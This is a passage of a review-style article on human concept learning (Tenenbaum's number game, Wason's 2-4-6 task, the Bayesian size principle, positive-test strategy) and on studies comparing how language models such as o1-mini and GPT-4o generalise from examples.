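# Large language models on concept-learning and rule-induction tasks

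## The tasks, the human results and the Bayesian account of them

Concept learning is working out from examples which things belong to a category. When a rule defines the category, such as "divisible by three" for 3, 6, 9 and so on, psychologists also call it rule induction. Induction is reasoning from particular cases to a general claim that goes beyond them. A child who hears the word "dog" used for two or three animals and then applies it to a fourth is doing induction. Psychologists study induction with small artificial tasks in which the learner sees a few numbers, shapes or nonsense words and has to find the rule behind them.

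Researchers now also give these tasks to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They do so partly because good human results are available for comparison. For at least one of the tasks, there are some 300,000 human judgements and a mathematical theory that accounts for the main pattern in how people answer. The tasks can also be divided into steps, and skill at one step does not guarantee skill at another. A learner has to think of candidate rules, weigh them against the examples and apply the favoured rule to new items. In some tasks, the learner also has to choose which item to ask about next.

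Most of the ideas come from the number game, where the learner is given examples, and the 2-4-6 task, where the learner has to seek them out.

### Why a few examples never settle the rule

Suppose a hidden rule applies to whole numbers from 1 to 100 and accepts 16, 8, 2 and 64. These examples fit "powers of two", the rule that comes to mind first, but they also fit "even numbers", "numbers below 70" and "powers of two except 4 and 32". A rule is consistent if every example so far satisfies it, and a rule's extension is the set of all items that satisfy it. Each of the other 96 numbers could be in or out, so $2^{96}$ extensions (about $8 \times 10^{28}$) contain all four examples, and a fifth example would only halve that number.

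Philosophers call this situation underdetermination. Tenenbaum used these four numbers in an experiment in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, and points out that the obvious rules are "in no way logically implied by the data". A learner who demanded logical proof would never settle on a rule. But people settle on one quickly and mostly agree on it, so they must be using something besides consistency to choose among the rules that fit.

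### The number game

Tenenbaum asked eight people to imagine a short computer program that answers "yes" or "no" to any number according to some simple concept. On each trial they saw one or four numbers that the program accepted and rated the probability that it would also accept each of 30 test numbers.

After seeing a single example, people rated most test numbers similarly, but gave slightly higher ratings to numbers that shared an arithmetic property with the example or were close to it. After seeing 16, they rated 8 above 9 and 6, and 17 above 87. After seeing 60, they rated 50 above 51, and 63 above 43.

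Four examples sharpened the ratings in ways that depended on the numbers. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, people rated nearly every test number close to 0 or close to 1, according to whether it was a power of two. They did the same for multiples of ten after 60, 80, 10 and 30. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which no simple arithmetic rule covers, people relied on closeness. They gave high ratings to numbers near the examples, and the ratings dropped below 0.5 for numbers more than two or three beyond the largest or smallest example. That distance was roughly the typical gap between neighbouring examples. All eight people produced more or less the same gradient, although logic does not determine where the ratings should drop.

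Eight participants is a small sample, and later work mostly relies on a much larger dataset from Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016). It has 606 participants and 255 example sets of one to four numbers, with every whole number from 1 to 100 as a query for each set. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025), which used the data to test language models, reports that about 12 people judged each pairing of set and query. That makes roughly 300,000 judgements across 25,500 pairings. Bigelow and Piantadosi report the same mixture of generalization by rule ("powers of two") and by distance ("numbers near 50").

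The two datasets recorded answers differently, which matters when comparing a model with them. Tenenbaum's participants gave graded ratings, while each person in the larger dataset answered yes or no, so a graded curve there shows the share of people who said yes. A smooth slope around 16 in that curve could mean that each person was unsure, or that people drew sharp lines in different places.

### The Bayesian account

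In Tenenbaum's explanation, people behave as if they were weighing many rules at once according to the laws of probability. His model has four components.

The first is the prior, $p(h)$, which is how plausible a rule $h$ is before the learner sees any examples. Tenenbaum allowed 5,083 candidate rules. Of these, 5,050 are intervals of consecutive numbers, one for every possible pair of endpoints from 1 to 100. The other 33 are mathematical properties such as odd, even, prime and square, the multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers with the same last digit. Half of the prior probability is split equally among the properties. The other half is split among the intervals, with the largest shares going to those about ten numbers long.

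Next comes the likelihood, $p(X \mid h)$: the probability of seeing exactly the examples $X$ if $h$ is the true rule. Write $|h|$ for the number of items in the extension of $h$. If each of $n$ examples is an independent random draw from that extension, each draw had a chance of $1/|h|$, and so

$$p(X \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n} \text{ if every example fits } h, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

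Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, which is how plausible the rule is once the examples are in:

$$p(h \mid X) = \frac{p(X \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(X \mid h')\,p(h')}$$

The last ingredient is hypothesis averaging. To judge whether a new number $y$ belongs to the concept $C$, the learner does not pick the best rule and apply it, but adds up the posteriors of all the rules that accept $y$:

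$$p(y \in C \mid X) = \sum_{h \,:\, y \in h} p(h \mid X)$$

The likelihood formula contains what Tenenbaum calls the size principle. A consistent rule with fewer members gets more support from the same examples, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Padmanabhan and colleagues give the example of 2, 16 and 4. The numbers from 1 to 100 include seven powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and fifty even numbers. After the first example, the likelihoods are 1/7 for "powers of two" and 1/50 for "even numbers", so with equal priors the odds favor "powers of two" by 50/7, or about 7 to 1. Each further example multiplies the odds by 50/7, so they are about 51 to 1 after the second and 364 to 1 after the third.

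If these two rules were the only candidates, the probability that the hidden rule accepts 12 would fall from 12% after one example to 2% after two and 0.3% after three. The probability for 8, which fits both rules, would stay at 1. Only six of the fifty even numbers are powers of two, so three random draws from the even numbers would all be powers of two about once in 580 tries. This literature often calls such an outcome a "suspicious coincidence".

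The account also explains why one example leaves people uncommitted. Sixteen is even, a square, a multiple of four and of eight, a power of two and of four, and a number that ends in six. If these seven properties have equal priors and the intervals are left out, "powers of four", which has only four members, gets a posterior of about 34%, "powers of two" gets 19% and "even numbers" 3%. No rule dominates, so averaging over them gives middling probabilities that other numbers belong to the concept: 39% for 8, which fits four of the seven properties, 16% for 6 and 14% for 9. Tenenbaum's participants also preferred 8 to the other two. The slight preference for 17 over 87 has to come from the intervals.

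With four examples, the outcome depends on whether one rule that covers few numbers is much more probable than the alternatives. For 16, 8, 2 and 64, "powers of two" is favored over "even numbers" by about 2,600 to 1, so the average over hypotheses is nearly the same as the prediction of that one rule. For 16, 23, 19 and 20, the best candidates are intervals of almost equal size. "Numbers from 16 to 23" has eight members and "numbers from 15 to 24" has ten, which gives the smaller interval an advantage of only $(10/8)^4$, or about 2.4. Dozens of overlapping intervals therefore keep some posterior probability, and the averaged prediction falls gradually on either side of the examples. The paper's main point was that a single mechanism can produce both rule-like and similarity-like answers, which many psychologists at the time attributed to separate systems.

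Tenenbaum compared the full model with two simpler versions. One keeps the averaging but drops the size principle, so all consistent rules have the same likelihood. It does well after one example but doesn't narrow its predictions after four. The other keeps the size principle but picks the smallest consistent rule instead of averaging, which works for powers of two but is far too narrow elsewhere. The full model accounted for 91% of the variance in people's ratings, against 74% for the version without the size principle and 47% for the version without averaging. He found a similar ordering (98%, 83% and 76%) in a word-learning task, in which people saw one or three toy animals with a label such as "blicket" and picked out other blickets from 24 objects. People restricted the word to Dalmatians after seeing three Dalmatians, but not after seeing one.

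These are good fits, but they depend more on the prior than the talk of a size principle suggests. The rule "powers of two except 4 and 32" has five members, while "powers of two" has seven, so after 16, 8, 2 and 64 the size principle gives the first rule a likelihood nearly four times as high. The set that contains just the four examples has a higher likelihood still. Nobody answers like that, and the model matches people here only because such rules are not among its 5,083 candidates. Tenenbaum modelled the candidates on the groupings that emerge when people judge the similarity of the digits 0 to 9, but he did have to supply them. The theory explains how a learner should weigh a given set of rules, but not where the rules come from.

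The size principle also holds only if the examples are drawn from the concept. Tenenbaum's instructions described them as random examples of numbers that the program accepts. If someone instead drew numbers from 1 to 100 without regard to the rule and reported whether the rule accepts each one, 16 would be equally likely to turn up whether the rule was "powers of two" or "even numbers", and a "yes" would support both equally. Every consistent rule would then have the same likelihood, and three powers of two in a row would be a coincidence. Psychologists call the first assumption strong sampling and the second weak sampling. An interactive number game from the Gureckis Lab lets the user switch between them and watch the posterior change. A learner who shows no preference for narrow rules may therefore be reasoning badly or may have assumed weak sampling.

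### The 2-4-6 task

The second task is forty years older and examines how people choose evidence. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule he had in mind. They had to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each. After each set, he told them whether it conformed. They kept a written record, so they did not have to rely on memory, and he asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. Students who announced a wrong rule carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

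The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". (The task is distinct from Wason's card selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to check a stated if-then rule, and which tests deduction.)

Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced anything. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up in twos; others were consecutive even numbers, multiples of the first number, and any series with equal steps. All of these are special cases of the true rule. Most students eventually found the rule; *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at 21. Ten of the thirteen who announced one wrong rule were right on their next try.

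The written records show how the two groups differed. One student who succeeded at once began with 12, 24, 36 and 8, 10, 12, then widened the steps with 2, 6, 10 and reversed the order with 6, 4, 2, the only one of her triples to get a "no". She also tried irregular gaps, such as 8, 54, 98, before she announced "ascending numbers". A student in the other group tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5, and announced that each number is two more than the last. All four triples fitted her rule, so the answers would have been "yes" whether the true rule was hers or the broader one.

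Wason measured this difference by comparing each triple with the reasons the student had written down so far and counting how many triples were incompatible or compatible with them. The ratio of incompatible to compatible triples averaged 1.79 for the six students whose first announcement was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong, though its exact value means little with only six students in one group. The successful students also collected more evidence before announcing a rule, averaging eight triples against fewer than four.

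Some students kept to a rule after Wason had told them it was wrong. The student who had announced "add two" next proposed that the middle number is the average of the other two, then that the two differences are equal, and then that one adds the same number each time. Except for a minor difference over descending series, these are three wordings of the same rule. She got the right answer only after she tried 1, 4, 9. Wason took such cases as a sign that people can change how they describe a concept without changing the concept they use, so a study that scores a learner's stated rule may misjudge what the learner has in mind.

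Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs in a task that does not look scientific. He drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses, not by accumulating favourable cases. Wason also considered another explanation, that the students mistook the task for a number-series puzzle with one right continuation. He thought this could explain the students who made one mistake but not those who made several.

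The much later Bayesian account makes the students' first guess, that the numbers go up in twos, look better than Wason allowed. There are 161,700 increasing triples of numbers from 1 to 100, and only 96 of them go up in steps of two. If 2, 4, 6 were a random draw from the hidden concept, then with equal priors the size principle would favour "goes up in twos" over "increasing" by nearly 1,700 to 1. But Wason had deliberately picked a triple with conspicuous features that were irrelevant to his rule, and the students had no way of knowing that. The calculation does not excuse a student who then asks only about triples that go up in twos, and most of the debate about the task has been about that choice of tests.

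### When a test can refute a guess

A positive test is a new item that fits the learner's current guess at the rule, and a negative test is one that does not. A student who guesses "goes up in twos" and tries 1, 3, 5 is making a positive test, whether the experimenter answers yes or no. Wason's students made mostly positive tests, and many later experiments found the same. Psychologists came to call this confirmation bias, and often treated it as simply an error.

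Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that testing items one expects to fit the rule need not be a mistake. They distinguished between testing items one expects not to fit the rule and testing items likely to prove one's guess wrong. The two coincide in Wason's task, but not in general. Which kind of test can refute a guess depends on how the set of items that fit the guess overlaps with the set that fit the true rule.

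Suppose the guess is "increasing by two" but the true rule is "increasing", so the guess is too narrow. The positive test 6, 8, 10 gets a "yes", and so does every other positive test, since any triple that goes up in twos also goes up. Positive tests therefore can't reveal the mistake. The negative test 2, 4, 7 also gets a "yes", which refutes the guess because the guess implies a "no".

Now suppose that the true rule is "consecutive even numbers" and the guess is still "increasing by two". The guess is now too broad. The negative test 2, 4, 7 gets a "no", as predicted, and so does every other negative test, because a triple that doesn't increase by two can't be consecutive even numbers in order. The positive test 1, 3, 5 also gets a "no", but the guess predicted a "yes", so this test refutes it. A student who followed Wason's lesson and made only negative tests would never discover that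 the guess was wrong.

| Guess "increasing by two" compared with the true rule | Example of a true rule | Can a positive test refute the guess? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Increasing | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 gets a "yes" |
| Too broad | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | No |
| Partly overlapping | Three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | Yes: 4, 6, 2 gets a "yes" |
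| No overlap | Decreasing | Yes, every one | Yes: 6, 4, 2 gets a "yes" |
| Identical | Increasing by two | No | No |

The fourth row cannot occur in Wason's version, because the learner starts with a triple that fits both the guess and the rule. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses the same five relations to judge the tests that language models choose.

A learner does not know which row applies. Klayman and Ha therefore asked which kind of test is the better bet in ignorance. Let $p$ be the share of all items that fit the true rule, and assume that the guess covers about the same share, which is reasonable for anyone who has a rough idea of how common the thing is. Then the items that the guess wrongly includes are as numerous as the items it wrongly leaves out. But the wrongly included ones sit inside the guess, a fraction $p$ of everything, while the ones left out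 lie scattered through the remaining $1-p$. It follows that

$$\frac{\text{chance that a positive test refutes the guess}}{\text{chance that a negative test refutes the guess}} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

When fewer than half of all items fit the rule, positive tests are more likely than negative ones to expose a wrong guess. They are nine times as likely to do so if one item in ten fits, and 99 times if one in a hundred fits. Klayman and Ha think that most hypotheses outside the laboratory concern rare things. One of their examples is the causes of schizophrenia, where a search for unexpected cases among people thought to be at no risk would find very few. Even Wason's rule covers only about a sixth of the triples that could be drawn from a large range of numbers, because three different numbers can be put in six orders and only one is increasing. For a guess of the right size, the odds would still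 favour positive tests by 5 to 1. Positive tests fail in the 2-4-6 task because the guess is far too narrow and lies wholly inside the true rule, so they cannot refute it.

On this view, people follow a positive test strategy, a habit that works well in many settings but badly in Wason's task. Klayman and Ha suspect that people remain unaware of the conditions under which it works because it works so often. So a count of positive tests, which most studies report as confirmation bias, cannot by itself show that a learner is reasoning badly. One also has to know whether the learner's guesses were too narrow or too broad.

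Positive testing can help even in Wason's own task. In a 1980 experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, Tweney and colleagues kept the increasing-numbers rule but labelled triples that fitted it "DAX" and all others "MED", instead of answering "yes" or "no". People did much better, although they made even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover, and a positive test of a guess about MED is a triple that they expect to lie outside DAX.

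## The number game: how models generalise from one to four examples

In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) tested o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, on the number game, using the 255 example sets from Bigelow and Piantadosi's human dataset. For each set they asked about every number from 1 to 100 and encouraged a direct yes or no. They repeated this ten times, for a total of 255,000 answers. They then compared the share of o1-mini's yes answers with the share of people who had said yes, and compared both with a version of Tenenbaum's Bayesian model.

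The clearest difference came after a single example. Shown just one number (10, 15 or 43), people accepted some numbers close to it and some that shared a property with it, such as other multiples of five. The Bayesian model predicted the same mixture, but o1-mini accepted little besides the example itself.

With two examples, the results depended on which numbers were shown. After 70 and 15, the answers from people, o1-mini and the Bayesian model all followed a rule that covers both numbers. After 10 and 3, people's acceptance fell off gradually with distance from the examples, but o1-mini's did not. With three examples, the answers from people and both models mostly followed rules.

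### Measuring the gap

To put a number on these differences, Bazigaran and Sohn used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The usual way to apply it here is to rescale each learner's 100 yes-rates so that they add up to 1. Call the two rescaled lists $P$ and $Q$, and their average $M$. Then

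$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = H(M) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}, \qquad H(P) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

Suppose one learner accepts only 16 and another accepts 16 and 8. The first distribution has all its weight on 16 and an entropy of 0, while the second has half its weight on each number and an entropy of 1. The average of the two distributions has three quarters of its weight on 16 and one quarter on 8, which gives an entropy of 0.81. Subtracting the mean of the two learners' entropies, 0.5, gives a divergence of 0.31. The divergence would be 0.69 if the second learner accepted all seven powers of two, and 0.93 if it accepted all fifty even numbers. A learner who accepts only the example therefore diverges substantially from any learner who generalises beyond it.

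Bazigaran and Sohn found that the average divergence from the baseline Bayesian model was 0.36 for people and 0.56 for o1-mini. People were also closer to the Bayesian model than to o1-mini. Bazigaran and Sohn give the range of the divergence measure but not the formula they used, so these figures are more useful for comparison with one another than as absolute distances.

The gap was widest with a single example and narrowed as the number of examples grew. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were. People's distance from the Bayesian model hardly changed with the number of examples. Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that o1-mini needs more examples than people do before it generalizes.

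### Altering the Bayesian model

To find out why, they fitted the Bayesian model to each learner by adjusting two numbers. The first was the rule preference, the share of the prior that goes to mathematical rules rather than intervals. It is 0.5 in the baseline, but the best fit was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, which means the model fitted to o1-mini gave intervals no weight. The second was the lapse rate, which allows for answers that follow no rule. Its best fit was 0.15 for people and 0 for o1-mini.

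They also built three versions of the model with parts removed. The first drops the size principle. The second applies only the most probable rule instead of averaging over rules. The third also drops the prior, so it applies the rule with the highest likelihood (maximum likelihood).

| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.36 | 0.56 |
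| Baseline with adjusted rule preference and lapse rate | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Single most probable rule | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The altered models rank in opposite orders for people and o1-mini. Maximum likelihood matches people worst and o1-mini best. Its advantage for o1-mini comes largely from the sets with one example.

Given the single example 16, maximum likelihood selects the hypothesis "16 and nothing else", which excludes the other 99 numbers. This hypothesis is available because the model's intervals include those that contain a single number. It has one member, so its likelihood is 1, while "powers of four", the narrowest mathematical rule that fits, has a likelihood of 1/4.

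The prior keeps the full model from doing the same. Giving half the prior probability to Tenenbaum's 33 properties and half to his 5,050 intervals makes a property about 153 times as plausible as an interval on average. With that ratio, "powers of four" is about 38 times as probable as "16 and nothing else", even though its likelihood is only a quarter as high.

Maximum likelihood also reproduces the effect of extra examples. After 70 and 15, it selects "multiples of five", which has 20 members, over the smallest interval that covers both numbers, which has 56. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, it selects "powers of two" by a wide margin, as the full model does. A learner that always picks the smallest consistent rule will therefore not generalise from one example, but will behave much like a Bayesian learner after four. This procedure was also the worst match for people in Tenenbaum's comparison.

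### Does o1-mini really use maximum likelihood?

The two diagnoses don't fit together well. A rule preference of 1 removes every interval, including "16 and nothing else", the candidate that the maximum-likelihood account depends on. With only rules left, the averaging model has to generalize from 16. If the seven properties of 16 listed earlier have equal priors, the model gives 64 a probability of 86%, because 64 has six of them, all but ending in 6.

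The fitted value of 1 may be a compromise. Intervals in the averaging model produce gradual slopes around the examples, and o1-mini's answers had none, so removing the intervals improves the fit. But a learner can use intervals without producing a slope. For example, after 10 and 3, maximum likelihood accepts every number from 3 to 10 and rejects 11. The fitted value therefore can't show that o1-mini lacks the idea of a range of nearby numbers. Even with that value, the averaging model is further from o1-mini's answers than maximum likelihood is (0.49 against 0.42).

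Separate evidence indicates that language models are sensitive to how close numbers are. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Numerical distance, on a scale that compresses large numbers, explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings. Adding the number of digits that must be changed to turn one number into the other raised this to about 73%. They did not test o1-mini, but their result makes it less likely that such models lack any sense of numerical closeness. Bazigaran and Sohn suggest that o1-mini's number sense lacks fully developed similarity-based concepts, but the model may have such concepts and not have used them in the number game.

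The yes/no format may also cause the sharp answers. Suppose a learner averages over all the rules, as the theory prescribes, and says "yes" whenever the probability is above one half. With the seven properties of 16, only 1, 4, 16 and 64 have probabilities above one half. The learner would accept these four in all ten runs and reject everything else, as if it had picked "powers of four" and ignored the alternatives.

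Averaging over many people can turn such sharp answers into a graded curve, but ten runs of one model may not differ the way people do. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 258 psychology experiments to 50 models in *CogGym* and found that repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from different people. The variation was 72% of the human level for GPT-5.2 and 10% for Claude Opus. A good match with a single-rule model is therefore weak evidence that o1-mini considered only one rule.

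But the format can't explain the one-example result, because a learner of this kind would still accept 64 after seeing 16. The wording of the question matters more there. Bigelow and Piantadosi asked people what *other* numbers were likely to belong to the set, which implies that there are some. Bazigaran and Sohn say they kept close to the human experiment but describe their prompt only as minimal instructions. If the prompt didn't imply that the concept had other members, "only 16" was a reasonable answer. A model might even take the question literally and check whether 8 is in a set containing only 16.

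A literal reading can't fully explain the results either, because o1-mini did go beyond the examples when it had two or three. But a single number shows no pattern, so a literal reading would be most likely in that case. An easy test would be to tell the model that the hidden program accepts several numbers, or to ask for a probability instead of a yes or no. Bazigaran and Sohn leave changes to the prompt for later work. Until someone tries them, the safest conclusion is that o1-mini did not generalise from one example under these instructions. Maximum likelihood describes that behaviour well, but so do other explanations.

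### Where the Bayesian model misses people

The table also shows, surprisingly, that people were slightly closer to the model without the size principle (0.33) than to the baseline that includes it (0.36). The model closest to people (0.30) does include the principle, but it also has two adjusted parameters, so the comparison isn't fair. These figures give little support to the size principle, even though psychologists often use this task to illustrate it.

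That isn't enough reason to drop the size principle, because Tenenbaum's model needed it to match his participants' graded ratings well. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested it more directly on a range of other datasets and also found support for it. But some part of the classic model evidently doesn't match how people generalize in the larger dataset.

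Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, trained a neural network of about 30 million parameters in two stages. They first trained it to imitate Tenenbaum's model on 100,000 made-up example sets, until the two gave almost identical predictions (a correlation of 0.997). They then trained it on people's answers to 178 of the 255 sets. The network is not a language model and had no other training.

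On 51 sets the network had not seen, its predictions correlated at 0.81 with the share of people who said yes, compared with 0.66 for the classic Bayesian model. A network that skipped the first stage reached only 0.54, so the Bayesian model was a useful starting point.

People depart from the Bayesian model on two of the unseen sets. One is 66 and 78, for which the model gives "multiples of six" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05. The trained network's predictions are closer to people's answers, and are best described with a weight of 0.46 on "even numbers". Much of the Bayesian model's preference comes from the size principle. There are 16 multiples of six up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so two examples favour the narrower rule by $(50/16)^2$, or nearly 10 to 1. People either don't notice the narrower rule or don't find it that much more convincing.

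After 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of eight" a probability of 0.89. People also accepted other even numbers and numbers ending in eight, although 80 doesn't end in eight. They accepted all the numbers in the eighties too, which even the trained network did not predict. The classic model excludes any rule that one of the examples violates, because that rule's likelihood is zero.

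Adjusting the model's prior, for instance by making "even numbers" more plausible from the start, barely improves its fit. When Lake and colleagues fitted a separate prior for each of 5,084 candidate rules, the correlation rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. It rose to 0.78 when they also let each rule have its own likelihood for every number, which gives up both the size principle and strict membership. Most of the mismatch therefore seems to come from how the classic model connects rules to examples, rather than from which rules it favours beforehand.

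The classic Bayesian model is a reasonable benchmark for o1-mini, but o1-mini's distance from it doesn't measure its distance from people. With four examples, people and o1-mini are about equally far from the Bayesian model, but they could still be far from each other.

### Other models, older and newer

Bazigaran and Sohn also tried three models that don't produce a long chain of thought by default, and found that they behaved less like people than o1-mini did. DeepSeek-V3 mostly accepted only the examples. GPT-4o generalized to some extent, mixing several concepts (their appendix names the smaller GPT-4o-mini instead). Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, often accepted nearly every number or none at all. This happened most at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most likely answer.

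Bazigaran and Sohn attribute these differences to the models' design and training. For these models, they show answers only for selected sets and report no divergences. Trouble with the yes/no format may also explain why Llama-3-8B accepted everything or nothing, in which case its answers are weak evidence of how it weighs rules.

Wu and colleagues report one trial of the number game in detail for models in use in 2026. The examples were 15, 39 and 35, and the question was whether the program was likely to produce 41. Only two of the 11 people who judged it (18%) said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in all ten runs, giving the reason that all the numbers are odd. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that people hedge between "odd numbers" and "numbers in the teens and thirties", while the models commit to the first compact rule that fits.

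The trial is weaker evidence for that than it looks. The number 41 is odd and only two above the largest example, so most of the intervals that contain 15 and 39 also contain 41. Averaging over all of Tenenbaum's rules, with an equal split between properties and intervals, gives 41 a probability of about 80% or more. A learner who hedged as the Bayesian account describes would therefore also say yes, and on this trial the people's answers are hard to explain, not the models'. Only the models' stated reason points to a single rule.

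Wu and colleagues also picked this trial from a ranking of those where models and people disagreed most, and they call such cases illustrative rather than representative. With so few people per trial, trials where the human figure happened to be unusual will tend to rank high. They give no separate score for the number game as a whole, so this trial can't show whether the 2026 models are closer to people than o1-mini was.

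## Preferring the narrowest rule, and how the prompt changes the preference

Suppose a program has produced 93, 43, 83 and 53. All four are odd, and all end in 3. Fifty of the numbers up to 100 are odd but only ten end in 3, so the size principle favours "ends in 3" by $5^4$, or 625 to 1. People's answers for this set follow "ends in 3" closely, but GPT-4o's did so only when the prompt listed the properties of each number.

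In April 2025, Padmanabhan and colleagues used many sets like this one to find out whether language models move towards the narrowest consistent rule as examples accumulate. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all released in 2023 or 2024.

### Working out which rule a model follows

Padmanabhan and colleagues took their number sets from Bigelow and Piantadosi's data and kept the 146 that fit at least two of Tenenbaum's 33 mathematical properties. A set that fits only one property can't reveal a preference. They left out the intervals. Each model answered yes or no for every number from 1 to 100, and they compared the accepted numbers with each consistent rule by means of the F1 score. If $Y$ is the set of accepted numbers and $h$ is the extension of a rule, then

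$$F_1(Y, h) = \frac{2\,|Y \cap h|}{|Y| + |h|}$$

The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no numbers. After seeing 2, 16 and 4, a learner who accepts all fifty even numbers scores 1 for "even numbers" and 0.21 for "powers of two". A learner who accepts only the seven powers of two scores 0.21 for "even numbers" and 1 for "powers of two".

The rule with the highest score counts as the learner's preferred rule. Padmanabhan and colleagues report how often this is the narrowest consistent rule, and the narrowest rule's average F1 score. If a learner notices suspicious coincidences, both figures should rise with the number of examples.

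The human answer for each number was the majority answer. The Bayesian model's answer counted as yes whenever its probability was at least one half. The comparison also included two baselines, one that always answers yes and one that answers at random. Both are almost bound to do badly, because indiscriminate answers overlap most with broad rules. After the examples 2, 16 and 4, always answering yes scores 0.67 for "even numbers" and 0.13 for "powers of two".

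To see whether the results depended on arithmetic, Padmanabhan and colleagues built a second game from 500 cities that web pages mention often. Its 18 rules cover things like continent, hemisphere, population and whether a city is a capital. Frankfurt and Marseille, for example, are both in Europe (116 of the 500 cities), in developed countries (284) and in the northern hemisphere (449). The game has 181 example sets and no human answers. Most sets grow one city at a time, so the effect of an extra example is easier to isolate than in the number game, where the sets of four don't extend the smaller ones.

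### Three prompts

The first prompt gives only the task, in words close to those that people saw. It describes a computer program that produces integers up to 100, lists numbers the program has produced, such as 64 and 96, and asks whether the model thinks the program will also produce another number, such as 49.

The second prompt puts worked demonstrations before the same question. In one, the program produced 36, 21, 75 and 84, and the answer for 24 is yes, because the numbers seem to be divisible by 3. In another, it produced 3, 17, 25 and 39, and the answer for 24 is no, because the numbers seem to be odd. Padmanabhan and colleagues call this a chain-of-thought prompt, but each demonstrated answer begins with yes or no, followed by the reason. A model that copies this format therefore answers before it writes any reasoning.

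The third prompt lists properties of each number. It describes 64 as even, a square, a cube, ending in 4, divisible by 4 and 8, and a power of 2, 4 and 8. It does the same for 96 and for 49, the number being asked about, and then asks for only a yes or no.

### What each model did

When the prompt contained only the task, both scores were low for all five models and usually no better than the baselines. They mostly didn't rise between one example and four, though GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four. People moved strongly towards the narrowest rule as they saw more examples, and the Bayesian model preferred it almost every time.

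The property list affected GPT-4o most, and with it GPT-4o followed the human pattern on numbers by both measures. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B became clearly more sensitive on cities but less so on numbers, and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear pattern. GPT-3.5 usually matched the narrowest rule better than any other rule, but its overlap with the narrowest rule grew only somewhat on numbers and not at all on cities.

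With worked demonstrations, GPT-4o behaved much as it did with the property list. The other models improved only occasionally, and usually by less. On numbers, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B did no better with demonstrations than with the task alone.

The share of items that each learner accepted helps to explain these results.

| Share of "yes" answers | Numbers: task alone | Numbers: demonstrations | Numbers: property list | Cities: task alone | Cities: demonstrations | Cities: property list |
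|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 78% | 79% | 40% | 46% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 59% | 23% | 76% | 98% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 12% | 68% | 56% | 44% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 38% | 7% | 42% | 51% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 11% | 25% | 85% | 21% | 30% |
| People | 24% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Bayesian model | 12% | – | – | 23% | – | – |

Padmanabhan and colleagues remark that the models mostly said yes when given the task alone. This is true of Llama-3-8B on numbers and GPT-4o on cities, but GPT-3.5 accepted only 4% of the numbers. The models therefore missed the narrow rule either by accepting too many items or by accepting too few. The same prompt can also make one model stricter and another more lenient. The property list cut Llama-3-8B's acceptances on numbers from 85% to 23% but raised Gemma-2-9B's from 42% to 68%.

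This also helps explain GPT-3.5's mixed result with the list. It accepted about 30 of the 500 cities (6%), while the Bayesian model accepted about 115. Even if all 30 belonged to a rule with 115 members, the F1 score would be only 0.41, although that rule could still be the best match.

With the property list, Llama-3-8B accepted numbers about as often as people did, but it didn't follow the narrowest rule the way people did.

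### Did the models lack the facts?

A model that doesn't know that 64 is a power of two can't prefer the rule "powers of two". Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore tested directly whether models knew such facts, asking, for example, whether 2 is an even number or Kinshasa is a capital. They also asked about whole sets, such as whether 16 and 32 are both divisible by 4.

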